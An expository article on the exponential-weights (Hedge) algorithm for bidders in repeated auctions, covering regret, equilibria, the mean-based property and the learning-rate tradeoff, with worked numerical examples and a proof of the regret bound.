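# Exponential weights as a learning rule for bidders and other strategic agents: regret guarantees, the learning rate and regularised variants

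## Repeated bidding under uncertainty and the measure of regret

Exponential weights is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, multiplies each total by a positive number called the learning rate, and plays each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Computer scientists also call the rule multiplicative weights or Hedge. The learner does not need a model of how the payoffs arise, so the rule is a natural candidate for a bidder who enters the same kind of auction thousands of times without knowing rivals' plans.

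Online advertising is the standard example. An advertiser typically enters its value for an ad slot on a website, and a software agent then bids on its behalf in a long sequence of auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) starts from this arrangement. For years most advertising exchanges ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The industry then switched to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and this made bidding much harder. *Learning to Bid Optimally and Efficiently in Adversarial First-price Auctions* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) dates the switch to 2017 for several well-known exchanges and to the end of 2019 for Google Ad Manager, the largest.

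### The auction and its payoffs

The auction runs for T rounds, a number known as the horizon. In each round the bidder wants one item, which is worth v to it, and it knows v. It picks a bid b from a list of N possible bids, say every whole cent up to some maximum, before it sees what anyone else has bid. Let m be the highest rival bid. If 1(b ≥ m) stands for a number that equals 1 when b is at least m and 0 otherwise, the bidder's payoff for the round is

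first-price auction: (v − b) · 1(b ≥ m)

second-price auction: (v − m) · 1(b ≥ m)

(Both formulas hand a tie to the bidder. Some models toss a coin instead, which matters only when two bids coincide exactly.)

In the second-price auction, the bid decides whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays if it wins. A bid of v wins exactly when m is at most v, which is when winning causes no loss, so no information about rivals could improve on it. In the first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a bid of v earns nothing, win or lose. To earn anything, the bidder has to bid below v, and how far below depends on m, which it does not know. With v = 1 and m = 0.4, the best bid is 0.4, which earns 0.6, while a bid of 0.39 loses and earns nothing.

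The traditional approach in game theory is to compute an equilibrium. Each bidder has a probability distribution over what the item is worth to its rivals, and works out a bidding strategy that is a best reply to their strategies. Han and colleagues object that a bidder in practice is unlikely to have a good model of its rivals' values, which this calculation requires. Equilibria can also be hard to compute. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, recalls the result that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every two-player game. Particular auctions may be easier than this worst case, but Kandasamy, in *Learning in Games*, remarks that players rarely solve for equilibria explicitly.

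Alternatively, the bidder can learn from how bids have fared in past rounds and adjust. The bidder makes no assumption about where m comes from. The sequence m₁, m₂, …, m_T may be random, produced by rivals who are themselves learning, or chosen by someone trying to harm the bidder. Because the sequence can come from any of these sources, "bidding well" needs a new definition.

### Regret

If m came from a fixed distribution, there would be one bid with the highest expected payoff, and learning would mean finding it. With an arbitrary sequence, Roth, in *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, points out, there is no optimal action waiting to be found, so the learner has to measure itself against some benchmark policy on the same sequence. The simplest benchmark is a single bid, repeated in every round. Write u(b, m) for the payoff from bid b against rival bid m, and b_t and m_t for the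 bids in round t. The regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = max over b of Σ u(b, m_t) − Σ u(b_t, m_t),

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. This is what the best fixed bid would have earned, chosen with hindsight, minus what the learner did earn. A learner that randomises takes the expected value of the second sum. The learner has no regret if R(T)/T tends to zero as T grows. Total regret may keep rising, so long as it rises more slowly than the number of rounds. The theory usually asks for this on every possible sequence, lucky or unlucky.

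Here is a three-round first-price auction with v = 1:

| Round | Highest rival bid | Learner's bid | Learner's payoff | Payoff from always bidding 0.3 | Payoff from always bidding 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The best fixed bid is 0.3, which would have earned 1.4. The bidder earned 0.8, so the regret is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. A bidder who knew the rival's bids in advance and matched them every round would have earned 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.8. Why not use that total as the benchmark?

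Because no learner could come near it. Suppose v = 1 and a fair coin sets m to 0 or 0.5 in each round. The clairvoyant earns 1 or 0.5, so 0.75 on average. Anyone who has to bid before the coin lands earns 0.5 on average at the very best, either by bidding 0 and winning half the time or by bidding 0.5 and always winning. The shortfall of 0.25 a round never shrinks, however clever the learner, and a yardstick that every rule fails by the same margin cannot tell good rules from bad. The best fixed bid also earns about 0.5 a round here, which a learner can hope to match. (In a second-price auction the question does not arise, since always bidding v is a fixed bid and already earns as much as the clairvoyant.)

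The benchmark is the best constant bid, so it ignores patterns in m. If m alternated predictably between 0 and 0.5, a bidder with v = 1 could have no regret and still earn only 0.5 a round, while following the pattern would earn 0.75. Regret can also be negative, when a learner that varies its bids beats every constant one. If the item's value changes from round to round, a constant bid is a weak benchmark. Han and colleagues allow such changes and compare the learner with rules that map values to bids. Stronger kinds of regret use other comparisons, such as what the learner would have earned by replacing one of its bids with another each time it used it.

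A subtler gap arises when rivals react. The first sum in the formula holds m₁, …, m_T fixed, but a different bid in round 1 might have led to different rival bids in round 2. For example, a bidder's high early bids might drive a competitor away. Measured by regret, those bids look wasteful, because lower bids would have won all the later rounds with the competitor gone. But lower bids might never have driven it away. Kandasamy, in *Online learning*, calls regret "a bit strange" against an opponent that adapts, but makes one exception for learning in games, where it is still meaningful.

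### What the bidder sees afterwards

How fast a bidder can learn depends on what it finds out when a round ends. With full feedback it can compute what every possible bid would have earned. With bandit feedback it sees only the payoff of the bid it made. (The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine that pays out, or doesn't, only on the lever somebody pulls.)

In a first-price auction, a bidder needs only the highest competing bid m for full feedback, because it can then compute the payoff (v − b) · 1(b ≥ m) of any bid b. If it bids 0.5 and learns only that it won, it knows that m was at most 0.5, but not whether a bid of 0.3 would also have won and saved it 0.2.

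Google's ad exchange tells every buyer who submits a valid bid the minimum it would have had to bid to win, whether it won or lost, according to the help page *Bid data sharing*. Han and colleagues build on this practice when they assume full feedback. Bidders in other markets learn less. *Learning to Bid in FCR Markets* (2026) studies auctions for frequency containment reserve, the standby capacity that keeps an electricity grid's frequency steady, where a bidder commonly observes only the price and the quantity it was allotted.

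### Why the obvious rule fails

Even with full feedback the most natural way to learn goes badly wrong. That way is to add up what each bid would have earned so far and play the one with the highest total. The literature calls it follow the leader. When payoffs come independently from one fixed distribution it works very well; Hartline notes that it is optimal there. Against an arbitrary sequence it can lose almost everything. Roth gives an example in terms of costs, which looks like this with payoffs between 0 and 1 and two actions, A and B:

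| Round | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Totals so far (A, B) | Leader played | Earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | A (tie) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 1 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5, 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.5, 2 | B | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.5, 2 | A | 0 |

The pattern of the last two rows repeats indefinitely. Whichever action leads earns nothing in the next round and loses the lead. After T rounds, follow the leader has earned 0.5 in total, while always playing A or always playing B would have earned about T/2. This happens because the half-point in round 1 keeps the two totals so close that each new payoff reverses their order.

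No deterministic rule, meaning one whose next choice is completely fixed by the past, can solve this problem, even if it waits a few rounds before switching or recognises alternation. Hartline proves this with an opponent who knows the rule and can therefore work out each choice in advance. In every round, the opponent gives the chosen action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, so the learner earns 0 over the whole game. With at least two actions available, the learner must have chosen one of them in no more than half of the T rounds, and that action had a payoff of 1 in all the rest. Always playing it would have earned at least T/2, so the regret is at least T/2 and regret per round never falls below one half.

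An opponent in an auction has less freedom to set payoffs, since a single number m fixes them all, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. Suppose a first-price auction has v = 1 and a list of allowed bids that includes 0 and 0.5. Whenever the deterministic bidder is about to bid below 0.5, the rival bids 0.5 and the bidder earns nothing. Otherwise, the rival bids 0, and the bidder earns at most 0.5 where a bid of 0 would have earned 1. If the bidder bids below 0.5 in k of the T rounds, it earns at most 0.5(T − k) in total. Always bidding 0.5 would have earned 0.5T, and always bidding 0 would have earned T − k. The regret is therefore at least the larger of 0.5k and 0.5(T − k), which is always at least T/4.

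The proof relies on the opponent predicting the bid, so the learner can avoid the problem by randomising. Suppose it bids 0 or 0.5 with equal probability and the rival has to commit before the draw. The learner earns 0.75 on average when m is 0 and 0.25 when m is 0.5. If the rival alternates, the learner averages 0.5 a round, which is as much as either fixed bid earns. Equal probabilities are not enough, however, because against a rival who always bids 0 the learner still averages 0.75, while a constant bid of 0 earns 1. The probabilities have to change with past results, but gradually enough that a small change in the bids' total payoffs does not make the learner switch from one bid to another.

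James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, found this combination in a 1957 paper on the repeated play of games. According to *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), a Hannan strategy plays at each stage a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves, and the 1957 paper bounds what Hannan called "modified regret". Few people noticed the paper, and Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suspect this was because of its cryptic writing and notation. It gained recognition only in the 1990s, after computer scientists working on online learning had rediscovered its significance.

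### When every bidder has no regret

So far the rivals could be anyone. If they too are learners without regret, something follows about the auction as a whole, and it involves a weaker relative of Nash equilibrium. Imagine a mediator who draws a whole list of bids, one for each bidder, from some joint distribution, and tells each bidder its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no bidder gains by committing in advance to one fixed bid and ignoring the mediator. For every bidder i and every fixed bid b′,

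E[uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(b′, b₋ᵢ)],

where b₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's bids and E for the average over the mediator's draws. In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently of one another. Here their bids may be correlated.

Real auctions have no mediator, but the history of play can serve as one. Hartline's proof does this by drawing one of the T rounds at random and recommending to each bidder the bid it made in that round. Following the recommendation gives bidder i its average payoff over the T rounds. Ignoring it and bidding b′ gives the average payoff b′ would have earned against the same rival bids. Bidder i therefore cannot gain by ignoring the recommendation exactly when its regret is zero or less. If its regret per round is small but positive, it can gain at most that amount. As regret per round vanishes for every bidder, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse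 correlated equilibria. *No-Regret Learning from Partially Observed Data in Repeated Auctions* (2019) states the result for bidders in this setting. The result also explains why regret makes sense among players who react to one another. Even if the regret formula doesn't fully capture an individual's alternatives, it matches the equilibrium condition term for term.

The frequencies of play approach equilibrium even though the players may never stop changing their moves. Hartline illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players keep switching to the best reply to the other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever. Each pair's share of the rounds tends to one sixth, and these shares form a correlated equilibrium.

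The result also doesn't determine what anyone pays. Kolumbus and Nisan give a first-price auction with two bidders, both with value 1, in which coin tosses break ties. In the Nash equilibrium, competition pushes both bids up to about 1 and the seller collects nearly everything. Suppose instead that in each round both bidders make the same bid, drawn with equal probability from 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. Each bidder wins half the time and earns about 0.271 a round on average. A bidder who switches to a fixed bid just above 0.46 wins in two of the four cases and earns just under 0.54 × 2/4 = 0.27. A fixed bid just above 0.64 or 0.73 also earns just under 0.27, and one just above 0 earns less than 0.25. No fixed bid earns more than following the shared pattern, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and the seller's average price in it is about 0.46. Kolumbus and Nisan add that for every coarse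 correlated equilibrium some no-regret algorithms converge to it, if necessary by following a prearranged schedule for as long as the other side does the same. A seller who knows only that its bidders have no regret therefore cannot tell whether to expect an average price near 1 or below 0.5.

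## How exponential weights turn past payoffs into bids

Exponential weights keeps a positive weight for each possible bid and uses these weights to choose bids at random, with probabilities that shift gradually. With full feedback, the bidder proceeds as follows.

1. Before the first round, give every bid b the weight w₁(b) = 1.
2. In round t, divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result, p_t(b), is the probability of bidding b.
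3. Draw one bid at random with these probabilities and submit it.
4. When the round ends, use the highest rival bid m_t to work out the payoff u(b, m_t) that each bid on the list would have earned.
5. Multiply each weight by exp(η · u(b, m_t)), where η is the learning rate, and go back to step 2.

Step 5 changes the weight of every bid, including those the bidder didn't make. The random draw determines the bidder's payoff in the round, but it doesn't affect what the bidder learns unless rivals react to it.

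Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If U_{t−1}(b) is the total that bid b would have earned in the first t − 1 rounds, its weight at the start of round t is therefore exp(η · U_{t−1}(b)), and the whole rule fits into one formula:

p_t(b) = exp(η · U_{t−1}(b)) / Σ exp(η · U_{t−1}(b′)),

where the sum runs over all the bids b′ on the list. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, apply the rule to a list of whole-number bids and leave out any bid at or above the item's value.

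The rule grew out of work on prediction. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) consider a forecaster who answers a series of yes-or-no questions using a pool of predictors. Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, and the forecaster gives the answer with the larger total weight behind it. After a wrong forecast, the forecaster multiplies the weight of every predictor that erred by a fixed number below 1. If that number is 0, a single mistake rules out a predictor for good, and the forecaster may run out of predictors. Any positive number avoids this. Littlestone and Warmuth also give a randomised version, which picks one predictor with probability proportional to its weight.

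In an auction, bids have to be scored by how much they earn, not just as right or wrong, because two winning bids can earn different amounts. Freund and Schapire's *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (1997) extended the method to any losses between 0 and 1 and called the result Hedge. Its example is a gambler who divides each race's stake among friends according to how well they have done so far. The starting weights can also differ, to reflect a prior opinion about which options will do well. Doubling a bid's starting weight has the same effect as crediting it with an imaginary past payoff of (ln 2)/η.

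### Four rounds of a first-price auction

Suppose the item is worth 0.8 to the bidder, who can bid 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Winning with these bids earns 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. The highest rival bids over four rounds are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.35, and the learning rate is 1. Where a cell has three numbers, they are for the bids 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, in that order.

| Round | Highest rival bid | Probabilities | Payoffs | Expected payoff | Totals after the round |
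| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.27, 0.40, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.066 | 0, 0.4, 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25, 0.37, 0.37 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.214 | 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 |

The row for round 2, for example, starts from the totals after round 1, which are 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The weights are exp(0) = 1, exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49 and exp(0.2) ≈ 1.22. They sum to about 3.71, and dividing each weight by that sum gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.40 and 0.33. Only the bid of 0.6 beats the rival's 0.5, so the expected payoff is 0.33 × 0.2, or about 0.066.

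After four rounds the weights are exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82, exp(1.2) ≈ 3.32 and exp(0.8) ≈ 2.23, which give probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 for the fifth round. The bidder's expected total is about 0.85. Always bidding 0.4 would have earned 1.2, so the regret is about 0.35.

The same four rounds look different at other learning rates:

| Learning rate | Probabilities for round 5 | Expected total over four rounds |
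| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.865 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.04, 0.84, 0.11 | 0.841 |

At a rate of 5, the bidder has nearly settled on the best bid but has earned less than at either of the other two rates, because of the order of the rival's bids. The bid of 0.4 took the lead in round 1 but lost in round 2, and in round 3 a bid of 0.2 would have earned the most, though it had earned nothing until then. Four rounds are far too few to prefer one rate over another, but they show that reacting faster isn't always better.

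### A linear factor instead of an exponential one

Many papers replace the factor exp(η · payoff) in step 5 with 1 + ε · payoff, where ε is a small positive number. The survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) uses this linear form. The two factors are close because exp(x) ≈ 1 + x when x is small. Since ln(1 + x) is x − x²/2 plus smaller terms, for payoffs between 0 and 1 the linear factor raises the logarithm of a weight in each round by at most ε²/2 less than the exponential factor with η = ε would.

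In the example with ε = 1, the linear factor gives final probabilities of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.32, compared with 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 from the exponential factor. At ε = 0.1, the probabilities differ by less than 0.0003. The linear factor slightly favours bids that earn steadily, while the exponential factor depends only on the total payoff. At ε = 1, the bid of 0.6 earned 0.2 four times, so the linear factor multiplies its weight by 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07, whereas a single payoff of 0.8 would have multiplied it by 1.8.

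For most purposes, the choice between the two kinds of factor doesn't matter. Freund and Schapire show that one proof, with minor changes, covers both and anything in between. The regret guarantees differ slightly, though, and Arora and colleagues note that some applications outside auctions need the linear form to get the best bounds.

Some papers write the exponential factor with other parameters. Freund and Schapire multiply each weight by β raised to the power of the loss, with β below 1, which corresponds to a learning rate of ln(1/β). Hartline raises 1 + ε to the power of a bid's total payoff divided by h, the largest payoff possible in a round. The learning rate is then ln(1 + ε)/h, so at ε = 1 a bid's weight doubles after each round in which the bid would have earned h.

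### Only the gaps between totals matter

Dividing the formula for one bid by the formula for another cancels the sum in the denominator. What remains, after taking logarithms, is

ln( p_t(b) / p_t(b′) ) = η · ( U_{t−1}(b) − U_{t−1}(b′) ).

The log of the ratio of two bids' probabilities equals the learning rate η times the gap between their total payoffs. In the example, the bid of 0.4 has earned 0.4 more than the bid of 0.6 after four rounds, so it is exp(0.4) ≈ 1.5 times as likely at η = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely at η = 5. For one bid to become a hundred times as likely as another, it needs a payoff lead of ln(100)/η, or about 4.6/η. A bid that gains 0.1 a round on another reaches that lead after about 46 rounds at η = 1 and about 460 at η = 0.1.

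The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the bids' total payoffs, so a round in which every bid would have earned the same leaves them unchanged. If the rival had bid 0.7 in some round of the example, all three bids would have lost and the probabilities would have stayed the same. Subtracting the largest total from every total doesn't affect the probabilities either, and programmers do this before taking exponentials because exp(1000) is too large for an ordinary floating-point number. The gaps do depend on the unit of payoff, so a bidder who switches from dollars to cents multiplies every gap by 100 and has to divide η by 100 to keep bidding as before.

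The totals do not depend on the order of the payoffs, so a payoff from the first round counts as much as one from the last. If the four rounds of the example were played in any other order, the probabilities for round 5 would be the same, although the bidder might earn slightly more or less over those rounds.

As the learning rate η approaches zero, every ratio approaches 1 and the bidder chooses uniformly at random, whatever the past payoffs. As η grows, the rule approaches follow the leader, with ties split evenly. In the alternating sequence from the previous section, where follow the leader did badly, the leader is never more than 0.5 ahead. Exponential weights at η = 5 therefore still plays the other action, the one that pays, with probability 0.08 and earns about 0.08 a round. At η = 1 it earns 0.38, and at η = 0.1 it earns 0.49, close to the 0.5 of either fixed action.

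### Adding noise to the totals

A bidder can also soften follow the leader by adding a random number to each bid's total payoff and playing the bid with the highest result. Arora and colleagues describe Hannan's algorithm this way. For one kind of noise, it is identical to exponential weights, an observation they credit to Adam Kalai.

The method draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 for each bid, computes g = −ln(−ln r), which has a Gumbel distribution, and adds g/η to the bid's total U. It then picks the bid with the highest U + g/η. To see why this reproduces exponential weights, let s = −ln r, so that g = −ln s. The bid with the highest U + g/η also has the highest exp(ηU)/s, since one is an increasing function of the other. Because exp(ηU) is the bid's weight w, the method picks the bid with the lowest s/w.

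Now s behaves like the waiting time for an alarm clock that is equally likely to ring at every moment and rings after one minute on average. Dividing s by w makes the clock run w times as fast. With one clock per bid, the chance that a particular clock rings first is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds, which is w(b)/Σ w(b′), the probability in step 2.

In this view, the learning rate η sets the size of the noise, since g/η has a standard deviation of about 1.28/η. At η = 1, that is about three times the 0.4 by which the best bid in the example leads the second best, so the bidder chooses the best bid less than half the time. At η = 5, the standard deviation falls to about 0.26, and the bidder chooses the best bid 84% of the time.

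In Hannan's algorithm, as Arora and colleagues present it, a single draw of noise before the first round is enough to give each later round the right probabilities. But nothing about the bidder's play is random after that draw, so a rival who watches for long enough could begin to predict it. Hartline therefore recommends drawing new noise in each round when the other side can adapt.

### The mean-based property

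The log-ratio formula implies that a bid far behind the leader is almost never played. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, turned this property into a definition that covers many other learning rules. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a learner with a horizon of T rounds is γ-mean-based if, in every round, any bid whose total payoff trails another bid's by more than γT is played with probability at most γ. The learner is mean-based if this holds for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows.

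For exponential weights the proof is short. Suppose that bid b lags behind bid b′ by more than γT before round t. The denominator of p_t(b) is a sum of positive weights, one of which belongs to b′, so dropping all the others can only make the fraction larger:

p_t(b) ≤ w_t(b)/w_t(b′) = exp(−η · (U_{t−1}(b′) − U_{t−1}(b))) < exp(−ηγT).

The remaining step is to find a γ for which exp(−ηγT) is at most γ. Setting γ = ln(ηT)/(ηT) makes exp(−ηγT) equal to 1/(ηT), which is at most γ when ηT is at least e ≈ 2.72. Braverman and colleagues use the learning rate η = √(ln N / T), where N is the number of bids. Then ηT = √(T ln N), which grows without limit as T increases, so γ tends to zero.

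(Their own proof has a γ twice as large. Their totals include the payoff of round t itself, which the bidder hasn't seen when it bids. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, show that a learner satisfying either version satisfies the other as well, with a γ that is larger by roughly 1/t.)

With three bids and 10,000 rounds, this learning rate is about 0.0105 and γ is about 0.044. A bid that has fallen 444 behind in total payoff therefore has a probability below 0.01. No bid can be that far behind before round 445, so the definition does not restrict the first 444 rounds. Over a million rounds, γ falls to about 0.007.

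A bidder who doesn't know the horizon needs a version without T. Deng and colleagues compare average payoffs instead of totals, and require a threshold γ_t that falls towards zero. The learning rate then has to fall over time too, and the two ways of writing the rule are no longer equivalent. If the bidder applies the current rate to the whole total, as in the one-line formula, all past rounds count equally and the rule is mean-based. If the bidder instead multiplies each weight by exp(η_t · payoff) every round, as in step 5, early payoffs permanently count more than later ones because they were multiplied by a higher rate. Deng and colleagues point out that this second version is not mean-based.

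The difference can be large. Let η_t = 1/√t, and suppose that action A earns 1 in each of the first 4,000 rounds and action B earns 1 in each of the next 6,000. B's total payoff is now 2,000 higher than A's. But under the second version, the logarithm of A's weight is about 125 and the logarithm of B's is about 74, so the learner still plays A in almost every round.

Under bandit feedback the property is harder to achieve, because the bidder has to try a bid to learn that it is poor, and the cap on that bid's probability limits how often the bidder can try it. Durmann and Kleber prove that this conflict prevents γ_t from shrinking faster than 1/√t for any learner of this kind.

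Being mean-based does not guarantee good performance. Follow the leader never plays a bid whose total past payoff is below the highest, so it meets the definition with γ = 0, yet it can still lose almost everything. Durmann and Kleber distinguish no-regret, which describes how the learner has performed so far, from mean-based, which describes what it will do next.

In a longer run of the auction from the worked example, the rival bids 0.1 for 1,000 rounds and then 0.3 for 500, and the bidder uses exponential weights at η = 0.1. After the first 1,000 rounds, a constant bid of 0.2 would have earned 600 and a constant bid of 0.4 would have earned 400. From then on, a bid of 0.2 always loses, while a bid of 0.4 earns 0.4 a round and takes all 500 rounds to make up the difference. For the first 400 of those rounds, the bidder still bids 0.2 at least 98% of the time and loses whenever it does.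 Yet its regret over the 1,500 rounds is only about 4, because neither constant bid would have earned more than 600 in total.

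## The regret guarantee and the two costs the learning rate trades off

Exponential weights keeps regret low on every sequence of rival bids, even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses the sequence. With full feedback, N possible bids and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret after T rounds satisfies

R(T) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) proves this bound for losses instead of payoffs. Defining the loss as 1 minus the payoff converts one version into the other without changing the regret. The bound's first term shrinks as the learning rate η rises and the second grows, so neither a very low nor a very high rate gives a useful guarantee.

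### The proof

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights after t rounds, W_t, which starts at W₀ = N. Let U* be the total payoff of the best fixed bid and Û the learner's expected total payoff. The sum must end up large if some bid has done well, and it can grow fast only if the learner is also earning a high expected payoff. Together, these two facts give a lower bound on Û in terms of U*.

For the first fact, every weight is positive, so W_T is at least as large as the weight of the best bid alone, which is exp(ηU*). Taking logarithms gives

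ln(W_T/W₀) ≥ ηU* − ln N.

For the second, recall that each round multiplies the weight of bid b by exp(η · u_t(b)), where u_t(b) is the payoff that b would have earned. The sum of the weights therefore grows by an average of these factors, and the averaging uses exactly the probabilities with which the learner bids:

W_t/W_{t−1} = Σ p_t(b) · exp(η · u_t(b)).

If all bids earned the same amount x, the right-hand side would be exp(ηx). When the payoffs differ, it exceeds the exponential of η times their average, because the exponential function curves upwards. Hoeffding's lemma limits the excess. For any random quantity X between 0 and 1,

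ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η · E[X] + η²/8.

The 8 comes from a bound on variance. As a function of η, the left-hand side starts at 0 with slope E[X], and its second derivative is always the variance of X under some reweighting of the probabilities. Since X lies between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4, the variance of a fair coin toss that gives 0 or 1. The left-hand side therefore rises above its tangent at η = 0 by at most (1/4) · η²/2 = η²/8.

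Here X is the payoff of the randomly drawn bid, so E[X] is what the learner expects to earn in the round. Adding up the T rounds gives

ln(W_T/W₀) ≤ ηÛ + η²T/8.

The two inequalities together imply ηU* − ln N ≤ ηÛ + η²T/8. Dividing by η and rearranging gives the bound on the regret, U* − Û.

In the four-round auction of the previous section, with η = 1, the sum of the weights rises from 3 to 7.37, and the logarithm of the ratio is 0.90. The first inequality gives a lower bound of 1.2 − ln 3 ≈ 0.10 on this logarithm, and the second gives an upper bound of 0.855 + 0.5 = 1.355. The theorem bounds the regret by about 1.60, while the actual regret was 0.35. Both inequalities are loose here. The first leaves out the weight on the two bids other than the best one, which was still more than half of the total. The second allows payoffs in a round to differ by as much as 1, but they never differed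 by more than 0.6.

The proof makes no assumption about how the rival bids arise, so the bound also holds when rivals react to what the bidder does. The bound concerns the expected payoff in each round, before the bid is drawn, and unlucky draws can make the actual total lower. Another inequality of Hoeffding's, in a version for dependent draws, shows that this shortfall exceeds √((T/2) ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. Over 10,000 rounds, the probability of a shortfall above about 122 is at most 5%.

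### The best fixed learning rate

A sum of the form A/η + Bη is smallest when its two terms are equal. Setting (ln N)/η = ηT/8 gives

η = √(8 ln N / T), and then R(T) ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

A bidder who can bid any whole cent from $0 to $1 has 101 possible bids. Over 10,000 rounds, the learning rate that minimises the regret bound is about 0.061. The bound is then about 152, or 0.015 a round, and each of its two terms contributes about 76.

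Playing four times as long doubles the bound on total regret and so halves the bound per round. To guarantee regret of at most 0.01 a round, the bidder needs about 23,000 rounds. Adding bids raises the bound on total regret much less, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. With bids in hundredths of a cent, the list has 10,001 entries, and the bound rises only from 152 to 215.

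The logarithm helps less when the list grows exponentially. In *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary*, Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues (2026) study a broker who chooses the rules under which a buyer and a seller trade in each round. They approximate the possible rules on a grid of width ε, and the logarithm of the number of rules on the grid is about 1/ε. The guarantee for exponential weights is then of order √(T/ε), so a finer grid makes it worse, while a coarser grid loses the broker more profit, in proportion to εT. Balancing the two gives regret of order T^(2/3). To reduce this to roughly √T, they need a different algorithm that exploits the similarity of neighbouring rules.

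### Payoffs on another scale

If payoffs range over [0, L], the bidder can divide them all by L and apply the theorem. In the original units, this gives

R(T) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηL²T/8,

with the best rate √(8 ln N / T)/L and a regret of at most L√((T/2) ln N). For an item worth 5 dollars, with 101 bids between 0 and 5 dollars and 10,000 rounds, the best rate falls to about 0.012 per dollar and the bound rises to about 760 dollars.

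L is the width of the range, wherever the range lies. The broker can gain or lose up to 1 in a round, so there L = 2. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (Potfer, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) analyses an auction in which a bidder competes for K identical units at a single price and values each unit at no more than 1. If the bidder never bids above its values, it earns between 0 and K a round, so L = K. Its bid is a list of K prices, so ln N also grows roughly in proportion to K. Putting both into the formula gives regret of order K^(3/2) · √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper reports the same rate from the literature for full feedback.

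Hoeffding's lemma depends only on the spread of payoffs within each round. If r_t is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in round t, the second term of the bound becomes (η/8) · Σ r_t². When the rival outbids the whole list, r_t is zero and the round adds nothing to the sum. Suppose this happens in 7,500 of the 10,000 rounds in the example with 101 bids. A bidder who knew this number in advance could double the learning rate and halve the bound to 76.

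### Learning slowly and chasing noise

Two simple inputs show that both terms reflect real regret, not an artefact of the proof. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, with equal starting weights.

In the first input, A pays 1 and B pays 0 in every round. After d rounds A is ahead by d, and the learner still plays B with probability 1/(exp(ηd) + 1), which is also its regret in the next round. Summing over the rounds gives

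1/2 + 1/(exp(η) + 1) + 1/(exp(2η) + 1) + …,

which for small η is close to the area under the curve 1/(exp(ηx) + 1). That area is (ln 2)/η. Regret approaches this figure and then stops growing, because the learner has settled on A. This is the cost of learning slowly, and it matches the first term of the bound with N = 2.

When only one of N actions ever earns anything, the corresponding figure is (ln N)/η. With 101 bids and the learning rate of 0.061, the good bid's probability starts at about 1% and takes 76 rounds to reach 50%. The total regret is also about 76, as if the bidder had earned nothing in those rounds and the full payoff in every round afterwards. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) uses the same kind of unchanging input to show that a low rate leads to high regret when each action is a combination of many components.

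In the second input, A pays 1 in odd rounds and B pays 1 in even rounds. Either action earns T/2 over the whole game, so there is nothing to learn, and a learner who ignored the payoffs and tossed a fair coin would have no regret. Exponential weights starts each pair of rounds with equal probabilities and earns 1/2. It then leans towards A, which has just paid, at the moment when B is about to pay, and earns only 1/(exp(η) + 1). The regret for the pair is 1/2 − 1/(exp(η) + 1), which equals (1/2) tanh(η/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Over T/2 pairs that makes

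(T/4) · tanh(η/2) ≈ ηT/8,

since tanh(x) is close to x when x is small. This is the cost of chasing noise, and it matches the second term.

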